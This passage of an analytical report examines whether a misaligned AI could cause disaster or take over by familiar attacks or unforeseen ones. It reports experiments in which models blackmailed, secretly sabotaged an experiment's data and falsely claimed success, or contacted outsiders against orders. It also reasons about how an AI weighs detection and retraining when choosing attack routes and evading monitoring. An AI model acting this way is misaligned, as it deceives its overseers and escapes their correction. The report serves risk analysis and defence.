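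The perfect scores may be misleading for two reasons. First, training on situations close to a test can improve the score without making the model behave better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but Anthropic found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Second, the models may recognise the test. In Haiku 4.5's documentation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the company does not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real situation of this kind.

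New scenarios still produce bad behaviour in some models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as a research agent at a simulated AI laboratory. The agent had already objected to its project, and the project leader had responded by restricting its permission to post in a discussion channel. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the file access it still had to replace data the experiment needed with blank data. It then reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly.

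Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although each sometimes overrode the team openly.

These figures do not measure how often agents sabotage real projects, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, Lynch and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory in which an agent pressured a software maintainer, who had rejected its code, by publishing a hostile article about them.

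### Would familiar steps really be enough?

The simplest objection is that people can take permissions away. A company might let an agent prepare payments but require a person to approve them. The agent would then have to deceive that person or find a flaw in the payment system.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition discourages close human oversight, because it makes a company slower than its rivals. This is plausible for routine work, where approving every step would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent, but less so for the few permissions that could allow the most damage, since a company can restrict those without restricting the rest.

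Restricting an AI's permissions also helps only if people restrict the right ones. In the simulated laboratory, the project leader stopped the agent from complaining in the discussion channel but left it able to change the experiment's files. A check that the data matched the approved version would have stopped this particular sabotage.

Karnofsky thinks a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AI systems, could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped system would find plenty of computing power to rent and little competition for it. But that system would first have to hack into enough servers to copy itself. So if people grant few permissions, even Karnofsky's argument relies more on software flaws and less on trust. Trust and permissions would be enough only where people have granted a lot of both.

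Another objection is that briefly changing someone's mind is very different from controlling them for years. The follow-up results support this, since most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months. Long-term manipulation would also give the victim more time to become suspicious or talk to someone else.

But some decisions can do harm even if the person later changes their mind. If an agent persuades an administrator to give it a password on Monday, the administrator's doubts on Friday may not matter unless somebody changes the password. An agent could also talk to the same person every day, which might maintain the effect or make the person tired of its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. For now, the evidence supports worrying more about single decisions than about lasting control.

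The most serious objection is that an AI's ability to blackmail an executive or redirect a payment doesn't show that it could survive a determined effort by governments to shut it down. A long plan can fail even when each step is easy. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. And if even one step can't be done with familiar methods, the AI has to invent a new one or give up the plan.

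Christiano and Kulveit et al. can reply that their scenarios avoid a direct confrontation. If people have already handed over the economy and the army, nobody is left to fight. Large-scale harm by ordinary means has some precedent. Kulveit et al. mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

The tobacco companies never took over a government, though, and many countries eventually restricted them. Familiar methods can seriously harm a company, and probably a whole country. It is much less certain that these methods could permanently disempower humanity, because the arguments for this depend on either coordination among huge numbers of AI systems or a long period in which people fail to change course.

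### Would the AI prefer these routes?

Even if familiar methods were enough, a misaligned AI might choose others. Suppose an agent could steal money by sending a false invoice, but only if the accountant who reads every invoice missed it. If the agent also knew of an obscure flaw in the payment system that nobody was monitoring, it might be less likely to get caught exploiting that instead.

Most of the arguments above concern only whether familiar routes would be enough. Karnofsky assumes the AI systems are hostile and asks whether they could win, so he does not need to show which route they would prefer. The argument from Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on the AI systems preferring anything.

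The experiments offer slightly more evidence about which methods an AI would prefer. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found evidence of fraud on a company founder's laptop. It sent details to a lawyer and later warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. It used ordinary messages, which suggests that agents use the tools they already have. But the scenario gave it an easy way to send messages and no particular reason to look for a less familiar method.

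The simulated laboratory is more informative because the agent considered an alternative. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it, and concluded that it should "intervene subtly". It then looked for a way to do so and found that the software loaded a file without checking it. Programmers have long known about this kind of mistake, but nobody on the simulated team seems to have noticed this one.

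The agent stayed within its permissions, but it seems to have chosen its method because the team was unlikely to notice. Its search for such a method led it to a new instance of an old kind of flaw. This is one simulated case, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour, but it suggests that a preference for familiar methods could depend on how closely people watch for them.

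Closing familiar routes is worthwhile for defenders even if the AI prefers unfamiliar ones. If familiar routes are enough to cause disaster, the AI could fall back on them when an unfamiliar one fails. Whether closing them would be enough protection depends on how easily the AI could find another route.

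## How would patience, parallel copies, broad search and no profit motive change the choice?

How easily an attacker finds another route depends on the attacker as well as the defences. A misaligned AI might be able to wait for years, run many copies of itself and search more widely than any person, and it might want something other than money. Each of these properties can make a familiar attack more attractive, though people often cite them as reasons to expect novel ones. Simple arithmetic helps to show when they favour the familiar attack.

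### Scoring a route

Suppose an attacker gives each possible route a score:

score = sV − dL − c

Here s is the chance that the route succeeds, V is the value of success to the attacker, d is the chance that somebody detects the attempt, and L is what the attacker loses if that happens. The last term, c, is the time and resources spent on preparation, such as research into a new flaw. The attacker takes the route with the highest score, or waits if every score is below zero.

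The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose an AI has two routes to a goal that is worth 100 units of effort to it. The familiar route uses a stolen password and takes 1 unit to prepare. It works 30% of the time, and somebody detects it 40% of the time. The new route uses a flaw nobody has found before, most likely a new instance of a known kind. It works 60% of the time and somebody detects it only 5% of the time, but the research takes 60 units.

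A criminal who loses 10 if detected scores the familiar route, a stolen password, at 30 − 4 − 1 = 25 and the new route at 60 − 0.5 − 60 = −0.5, so he uses the password.

An AI might lose far more if it were caught, because its developers could retrain or delete it. If being detected would subtract 200 points and the research subtracts only 5, the familiar route now scores −51 and the new route scores 45, so the AI looks for a new flaw. If the research still subtracted 60, the new route would score −10, and the AI would wait.

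| Attacker | Familiar route | New route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal (L = 10, research costs 60) | 25 | −0.5 | Familiar route |
| AI (L = 200, research costs 5) | −51 | 45 | New route |
| AI (L = 200, research costs 60) | −51 | −10 | Wait |

Many AI agents can also misuse permissions they have been granted, an option that outside criminals lack. If this option has the same chances of success and detection as the new route but a preparation effort of only 1, it scores 49 for the AI and beats the new route even when research takes little effort.

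Misusing permissions has only a small lead, though. If better monitoring raised the chance of catching it from 5% to 8%, its score would fall to 43, and the AI would prefer the new flaw.

The criminal would also switch to the new route if the research cost were below 34.5. The AI would accept a research cost of up to 50 because the stolen password is too risky for it. An attacker that loses more by being detected is therefore willing to spend more on staying hidden.

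The most questionable number in the example is the 5% chance of detection. A new flaw may let an attacker in unnoticed, but monitoring software can still detect what the attacker does next. If the chance of detection were 30%, the new route would score −5 even if the research took little effort, and the AI would wait.

An attacker also has to guess these chances. Published reports give some idea of how often stolen passwords work, but there is no such evidence for a flaw that nobody has used. An AI with a lot to lose might therefore choose a route it understands over one that seems better but is untested.

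### Patience

Unlike most criminals, an AI might not need money soon, so it could study a system for months before attacking it. It could also hide this research among its ordinary work, which would make finding new weaknesses more practical.

Patience also lets an AI wait for an easier opening. The organization using it may give it more permissions as trust in it grows, or somebody may make a mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that an employee leaves a useful password where the AI can read it. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 65%. The AI could then use a familiar weakness without having done any research.

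But waiting has its own risks, and an AI that expects to lose its chance may act on odds that a more secure one would refuse. If there is also a 1% chance each week that the developers discover the AI's aims, the chance that they do so within the year is 41%. The AI may also expect a newer model to replace it. The scores above treat waiting as worth zero. If it were worth −20 instead, the AI with expensive research would take the new route, because −10 would be its best score.

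A new flaw can also be fixed while the AI waits, because defenders are using AI to look for the same flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a report by Mozilla on its use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. A granted permission normally lasts until someone revokes it, so it may be safer to save for later than a secret flaw.

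A long plan also requires the AI to keep track of what it has learned. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies of agents that perform penetration tests, which are authorized attacks to find a system's weaknesses. The agents could handle single stages of an attack but often lost track between them. They relied on outdated information, mixed up machines or passwords, and took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. On one benchmark, only 31% of attempts at a whole attack succeeded.

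Only five of the studies examined how agents keep their access to a system over time, so there is little direct evidence about patience. But an agent with these limitations would probably do better on short tasks than long ones, and using a password from a shared file takes fewer steps than most research projects.

### No profit motive

A criminal has little reason to spend more on an attack than it can earn him. A misaligned AI might want something with no market price, such as avoiding retraining, so its V could be enormous. If V rises from 100 to 1,000 for the AI with expensive research, the value of the new route rises from −10 to 530, and the AI no longer waits.

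A large V favours whichever route is most likely to succeed, whether new or familiar, because the downsides matter less by comparison. The new route scores higher here mostly because it is twice as likely to succeed as the familiar one. If the stolen password worked 90% of the time, it would score 819, and the AI would use it despite the high chance of detection.

The profit motive can also encourage research into new flaws, because a criminal can spread the cost over many victims, as in the Oracle campaign. If the criminal in the example used one new flaw against ten companies, the research would cost 6 per company, and the new route would score 53.5 for each, compared with 25 for a stolen password. An AI that wants one thing from one company has to justify the whole cost with a single attack.

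Repeated attempts still take money or computing power, even when nobody is trying to make a profit. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) puts the cost of 10,620 test runs at about $2,760, or 26 cents each. A million runs at that price would cost about $260,000, and somebody would probably notice the expense. If the AI used its employer's computers without permission, the unexplained usage could expose it.

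Checking the results adds work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Mythos found one low-severity bug in the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and produced several false positives, according to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The networking company Cisco warned that frontier models' claims about flaws are convincing but wrong too often to be useful without review.

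Cisco's researchers got better results when they made models verify their own findings, and a misaligned AI could check its findings too. But if it can only check a suspected flaw by trying it on the live system, each false lead gives someone another chance to notice the attempt.

When attempts take very little effort, the main result could be more ordinary attacks. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* predicts automated attacks on "secure-by-apathy" targets, which have been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. The essay is about criminal groups, but the point applies to a misaligned AI that needs extra computing power. It could take a little from each of many small organisations with weak passwords, even if none would be worth a human criminal's time.

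### Parallel copies and shared blind spots

A search that almost always fails can still succeed if enough searchers try it. If each of N copies has a chance q of finding a usable flaw, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.001, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but a thousand copies succeed 63% of the time.

Copies of one AI model are unlikely to be fully independent, because they all had the same training and may overlook the same things. Suppose that half of such flaws are invisible to every copy, and that each copy has a 0.002 chance of finding any given one of the others. A single copy's chance of finding a flaw picked at random is still 0.001. But a thousand copies now have only a 43% chance of finding it, and adding more copies can never raise that chance above 50%.

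| Number of copies | Independent searchers | Half of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 99% | just under 50% |

A shared blind spot barely limits what ten copies of an agent can do, but it greatly limits what five thousand can do. A small trial could therefore lead people to greatly overestimate how capable a large group of copies would be.

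Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a small test by the Israeli firm A Security, which built web applications with 14 planted flaws apiece and ran each of seven AI models on them three times. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86% of the flaws per run. GLM's three runs together found all of the flaws, but Gemini's found only 93%. If each run had missed flaws independently of the others, three runs together should have found more than 99%.

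DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best rate, 93% in every run, but its three runs together still did not find everything. Three runs are too few to measure precisely what a model consistently misses, and a single flaw that it missed every time might explain the shortfall. But GLM found what the other models missed, which suggests that a mixture of models would find more than the same number of copies of one model. A misaligned AI that could copy only itself would not have that advantage.

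*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde and Mendes, 2026) proposes evaluating penetration-testing agents cumulatively over repeated runs on realistic targets. Such results would help show how soon extra copies of an agent stop finding anything new.

More attempts also increase the attacker's risk of detection. If defenders notice one attempt in a thousand on average, they have a 63% chance of noticing at least one of a thousand independent attempts. Once developers catch one copy, they may inspect all the others, so a single detection could affect every copy.

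Parallel copies are most useful for work that defenders cannot see, such as studying a publicly available program on hardware the AI controls. This favours finding new instances of weaknesses. But a thousand copies of an agent run by an employer could also look for passwords in a thousand folders they already have permission to open.

### Schneier's argument about AI hackers

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier makes one of the best-known arguments that AI attackers would search differently from people. He defines a hack partly as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, which is close to what this report calls an unforeseen use. He applies the idea to any system of rules, so an AI could hack a tax code by finding a loophole in it.

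Schneier argues that people have to limit their hacking because they lack time and expertise and worry about their reputations and about punishment. An AI would not have the same limits, and would consider more solutions and more types of solution. It would also lack the shared understanding that leads people to rule some options out, such as snatching a cup from the nearest stranger when sent to fetch a coffee, even though nobody told them not to.

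One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop running into furniture and rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

The vacuum cleaner shows that a search can find an unforeseen use without any understanding or bad intent. But it could bump into the furniture repeatedly while it learned, and an attacker on a well-monitored network cannot fail as often without risking detection. Schneier also accepts that an AI needs clear rules, a defined goal and feedback on how well it is doing, so he expected ambiguous human institutions to be harder to hack than financial systems. Software gives clear feedback, but on someone else's live system, failed attempts may also trigger an alarm.

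His point about punishment also applies less well to a misaligned AI than to an AI someone uses as a tool. Retraining or deletion could deter a misaligned AI as much as prison deters a person, perhaps more. In the scoring example, the AI gives up the stolen password because the penalty for being detected is large.

Schneier wrote in a 2021 essay that computers accelerate hacking through speed, scale and scope. By scope he means that computers are everywhere, so a new technique may work in many places. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023) adds sophistication to the list, as does Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), which he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. They argue that AI agents need to excel in only one of the four to be useful.

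Speed, scale, scope and sophistication do not all favour finding new weaknesses. Speed lets an attacker exploit a published flaw before the owner installs the fix, and scale lets it try the same weak passwords on more machines. Scope makes a new flaw more valuable, because the attacker can use it against more targets. Only sophistication directly helps an attacker devise something that others could not.

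The 2025 essay claims that AI agents are sometimes more sophisticated than elite hackers, but much of its evidence is about quantity. For example, the AI company XBOW topped an American leaderboard for reporting flaws after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. The essay also says that the most skilled people will probably keep an edge for now.

### A broad search of a real network

Broad search can also mean checking many more machines for familiar weaknesses. If one machine in 2,000 still has its factory password, there is about a 98% chance that a network of 8,000 machines includes at least one. A person might never check that machine.

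Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied a search of roughly this size in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* identifies the university as Stanford. Participants had the same access as an ordinary student. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

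The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervisor planned the work, sub-agents investigated particular machines, and a separate component tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions for 16 hours each, one on OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models, but counted only the first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for its technical complexity and severity.

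| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings. All nine were of known kinds, including factory passwords on network equipment, directories and file shares that anyone could open, outdated software, and a file server that was already hosting malware. ARTEMIS scored higher than the winner on severity (54 points to 44) but lower on complexity (41.2 to 67.4).

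A broader search can lead to a familiar weakness, as it did with one old server. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a newer server of the same type. The old server had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in using a text-based tool that could ignore the outdated encryption.

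Parallel work also helped. Whenever ARTEMIS found something promising, it started a sub-agent to investigate, with up to eight running at once. By contrast, one of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable directory server early but never went back to it.

The best professionals were better than ARTEMIS at following up what they found. Eight of the ten discovered that they could control a Windows machine through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS found minor configuration errors in the same device, reported them and moved on. It also missed flaws that some professionals found in the university's web applications. These were apparently new instances of very old types of flaw.

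The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognise a promising pattern, and could usually carry out the attack once it had recognised one. In this case, searching more machines did not mean noticing more unusual things on each one.

Patience depended heavily on the software around the AI model. After less than 20 minutes, Codex with GPT-5 reported that it was finished. ARTEMIS could keep the same model working for 16 hours by summarising progress and starting a new session whenever the model stopped.

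The study is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had to hide. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, and the agents lost nothing by being noticed. The detection terms in the score, d and L, therefore had almost no effect. The sample was also too small for firm statistical conclusions, and the AI models date from 2025.

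### Later comparisons with people

Few studies compare agents with people. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the share at 12%. Researchers more often compare one agent with another. For example, *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older version of a penetration-testing agent, which needs a human operator, with a newer version that runs by itself on Claude Opus 4.8.

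Hacking competitions provide some of the missing evidence. Schneier recalls that an AI system called Mayhem competed against human teams in 2016 and came last. In 2021 he guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams in less than a decade.

In November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges in the NeuroGrid competition. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI teams, in which people oversaw the agents, solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The AI teams' advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty and smallest in areas the organisers considered creative.

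*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams. But the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, and the best human team solved all of them. At that time, AI seems to have added more speed and scale than sophistication. Newer models may have changed this. Competition challenges also have known solutions, so they are a poor test of whether an agent can find something nobody has thought of.

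Laboratory results may also not carry over to real networks. According to the review of 111 studies, an agent called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in 3. On the university network, Incalmo found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sequence of tasks, which left it stuck at the early stage of mapping. An attacker that needs a real network to match its plan is less likely to succeed than its laboratory score suggests, whether the plan is familiar or new.

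### When defenders search too

Defenders can use parallel copies and broad search too. Schneier expects this to favour defenders in the long run, because a software company could find and fix flaws in a product before releasing it. But he thinks the transition will be dangerous, because a lot of older software is already in use and some of it cannot be fixed.

If he is right, new instances will become harder to find in well-maintained software, so research will take more effort and be less likely to succeed. Attackers would then have more reason to look for old machines and careless permissions. But a company that fixes its software flaws may still not know which of its agents have too much access.

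Defenders also have to search for familiar weaknesses, even when they have good security rules. The university required monthly scans for known flaws and strict patching, but every professional still found at least one flaw that gave system or administrator-level access. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS found two servers with factory passwords and cost about $18 an hour to run. The university fixed all the flaws before Lin and colleagues published their results.

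## Why do some theorists expect routes that nobody foresaw?

Fixing known flaws protects an organisation only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Some theorists expect a capable misaligned AI to find other attacks, however careful the defenders are. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. He set out much of his reasoning on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

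The core of the argument is short:

1. A capable AI system considers more options than its overseers can list.
2. The overseers block the harmful options they can list.
3. So the harmful options that remain are ones they did not list.

The conclusion is nearly true by definition, because it follows from the overseers having blocked everything on their list. It is harder to show that a harmful route remains and that the AI could find and use it. The breadth of the AI's search is supposed to support those claims.

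Overseers often fail to block even the options they can list, as Verizon's figures on unfixed flaws show. The argument therefore applies to a world where defences are much better than they are now.

### Patching one option at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every prohibited drug. It then plans to invent a drug that isn't on the list. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying people to do so, and later running an advertising campaign for heroin. Eventually the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

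Each penalty removes an option but not the reason the AI chose it. Suppose the AI gives every option x a score U(x). The programmers change this to U(x) − P(x), where the penalty P is large for the options they have described and zero for everything else. If heroin scored well because it produced happiness, the best remaining option will probably produce happiness in much the same way.

These theorists expect unforeseen routes only when three conditions hold: the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, it has too many options for people to check them all, and people can't specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it fails the third condition because its rules define winning exactly, so a chess programmer doesn't have to keep adding patches.

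Human behaviour offers some support for this expectation. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, companies often adopt a similar one that barely complies with the law. An AI agent could respond to a security barrier in the same way. If it loses access to a password file, it might find the password in an old log.

But the nearest unblocked option is, by definition, close to the blocked one, as cocaine is to heroin. Blocking a familiar attack should therefore usually lead the AI to a new instance of a known weakness or an unforeseen use of something similar, and only rarely to a new class of weakness. The strangest option in the example, altering brains, appears because the AI has become more capable. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a version of Yudkowsky's list, also links new options to growing intelligence, and warns that problems may return after a first patch suppresses them.

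In the comments on the Arbital page, a commenter called Paul objects that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise something and then add penalties for the bad results. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something whatever their designers intended.

Paul's objection has some merit, because today's language models don't have a written goal with a list of penalties attached. But developers do train models against bad behaviour they have already seen, and this may leave similar gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations suggests that it does.

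Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do, which is safer than listing what it may not. This would stop the AI from inventing a new drug, but not from using something on the approved list in an unforeseen way. For example, an agent allowed to pay suppliers could pay one that it had secretly set up.

### Options that people cannot imagine

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be sure it won't knock the board over.

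An agent doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to find a route that nobody foresaw. It may be worse than people at most things and still surprise them by searching among options that they handle badly. Schneier's robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards is a good example.

Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that the rules of a game limit what a player can do. No program can beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses by playing well, but one that escaped onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent in the face.

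In what he calls strong uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. MIRI's list applies this to the human mind, which people understand poorly, and concludes that a superintelligence could manipulate its operators by methods that would look like magic to them.

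How plausible this is depends on how much is left to discover. An air conditioner relies on centuries of later science. People wrote the rules that ordinary business software follows, and most newly discovered flaws in it are of familiar kinds. There may be more undiscovered facts about biology or the brain, so the strong version is more plausible there.

So far, though, the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured in AI persuaders has an ordinary explanation, which is that the AIs write faster and at greater length than people. Those experiments show little about what a superintelligence could do, but they give no evidence that it would find anything like magic.

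### Predicting the winner without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, argues that people can be confident an AI would win a conflict even if nobody can describe how. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and was good at it.

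The page compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, each gets a probability of 5%.

The observer makes the same forecast of each program's next move but expects their games to end differently. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably seen something the observer missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So people can have good reason to expect a player to win without knowing its next move.

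This reply rebuts the claim that one must know the path to predict the result, but it doesn't show that a misaligned AI would win. People trusted Deep Blue's strength because they had seen it play. Also, both sides start a chess game with the same pieces, whereas people would start a conflict with an AI with nearly all the money, buildings and weapons. Even a very strong chess player can lose if they start with too few pieces.

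A strong chess program will normally take an undefended queen, just as a beginner would, so the chess comparison also isn't a reason to expect strange moves. The program is hard to predict mainly when the best move is hard to see.

### A visible plan as a lower bound

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes the idea more exact. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to a group of people, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own standards as the best strategy they can think of. If a is the agent's plan, b is the best plan people can see, and EU is expected value to the agent, then:

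EU(a) ≥ EU(b)

The page's example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose one person predicts that it will follow a plan that yields a thousand, but another person sees a way to make two thousand. An efficient AI would choose the first plan only if it was better than it looked or the alternative had a hidden problem. It might well choose a third plan that neither person had thought of.

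If a security team finds a workable escape route using a leaked password, an efficient misaligned AI that wants to escape its developers' control has at least one option as good as that. Any escape plan that people can see therefore sets a lower bound on how good the AI's best option is. The team can know that the system is unsafe without predicting which option the AI would choose.

The bound applies to what the AI values, which may not be the same as harm. An AI that could get what it wanted by doing its job would have no reason to use the leaked password. An AI could also prefer a plan that is less likely to succeed if failure would have milder consequences for it.

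In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky gives an example plan as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do. The AI orders biological materials from commercial suppliers and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to combine them, which produces microscopic machines that kill everyone. Email, bribery and mail order are familiar, but the microscopic machines would be a huge technical advance. Someone who doubts that such machines are possible can reject this lower bound and still worry about others, such as Karnofsky's scenario of many human-level systems working together.

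*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which steals money, manipulates people and uses an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares caution that real events would go differently.

The AI's plan could still be a familiar one. The formula uses ≥, so the best plan people can see may also be the best plan there is. In the scoring example earlier in this report, misusing a granted permission scored slightly higher than exploiting a newly discovered flaw, so an efficient AI would have considered the less familiar route and rejected it.

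Arbital acknowledges that no known agent is efficient in this sense outside very limited domains. Companies aren't, since outsiders often see a company's mistakes years before it corrects them. Current AI agents don't seem to be either, since ARTEMIS missed a route into the university network that most of the professionals found. So a plan that people can see is only a rough guide to what today's agents can do.

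A commenter on the page argues that AI could be dangerous without being better than people in every way. The person replying agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. A misaligned AI that misses many good plans may still find one that works.

### How much would closing the foreseen routes help?

If unforeseen routes always remain, closing the foreseen ones might seem pointless. A simple calculation shows why it isn't. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster by foreseen routes and a 10% chance by unforeseen ones, and that these chances are independent. The total risk is:

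1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

Cutting the foreseen risk to 5% reduces the total to 14.5%. Cutting it to zero leaves 10%.

The gain is smaller if the AI responds by searching harder for other routes. The table shows the total risk if that search raises the chance of an unforeseen disaster to 15% or 20%. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Risk from foreseen routes | Unforeseen risk stays at 10% | Unforeseen risk rises to 15% | Unforeseen risk rises to 20% |
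|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | – | – |
| 5% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 24% |
| 0% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Closing foreseen routes would still help even if the unforeseen risk doubled. With the foreseen risk at 5%, the unforeseen risk would have to rise above 24% to cancel the benefit. That could happen if the AI used familiar routes only because they were slightly easier and had a good alternative ready.

The calculation also suggests cutting the foreseen risk first. Halving the unforeseen risk at the start reduces the total only from 28% to 24%, while cutting the foreseen risk to 5% reduces it to 14.5%. After that cut, halving the unforeseen risk reduces the total to just under 10%, about the same as closing every remaining foreseen route.

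Some measures reduce both risks. For example, removing an agent's internet access blocks many routes, both listed and unlisted. The two chances would then no longer be independent, and the benefit could be larger than the table shows.

As defenders close familiar routes, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies better to a well-defended AI laboratory than to a typical company.

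### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose account of a gradual loss of control appears earlier in this report, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) and accepted much of it. He thinks AI systems could disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, and that people too often replace this possibility with more boring stories. He also sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if extremely powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm.

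He mainly disagrees about what would happen first. He argues that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with molecular machines, earlier systems would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. He expects AI abilities to grow gradually. Developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and this would weed out a system that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity.

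Christiano also doubts that AI systems will necessarily understand the world very differently from people. They may learn much of how to think by predicting human writing, and may do science in ways that people would recognise. Their speed and low cost could transform the world well before they understand much that humans don't. If he is right, the first dangerous system might rely on doing familiar things faster and more cheaply.

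Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps in capability. According to MIRI's list, many problems will not appear while systems are weak enough to be safe, and a fast gain in capability could produce several of them at once. A system has no real opportunity to overthrow its operators until it is powerful enough to succeed, so its earlier behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do then.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits Christiano's account fairly well. Agents attacked real systems through ordinary weaknesses, and Mozilla used similar technology to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, while nobody has reported an AI building molecular machines. But Yudkowsky's claim is about more capable systems, so it is also compatible with this evidence.

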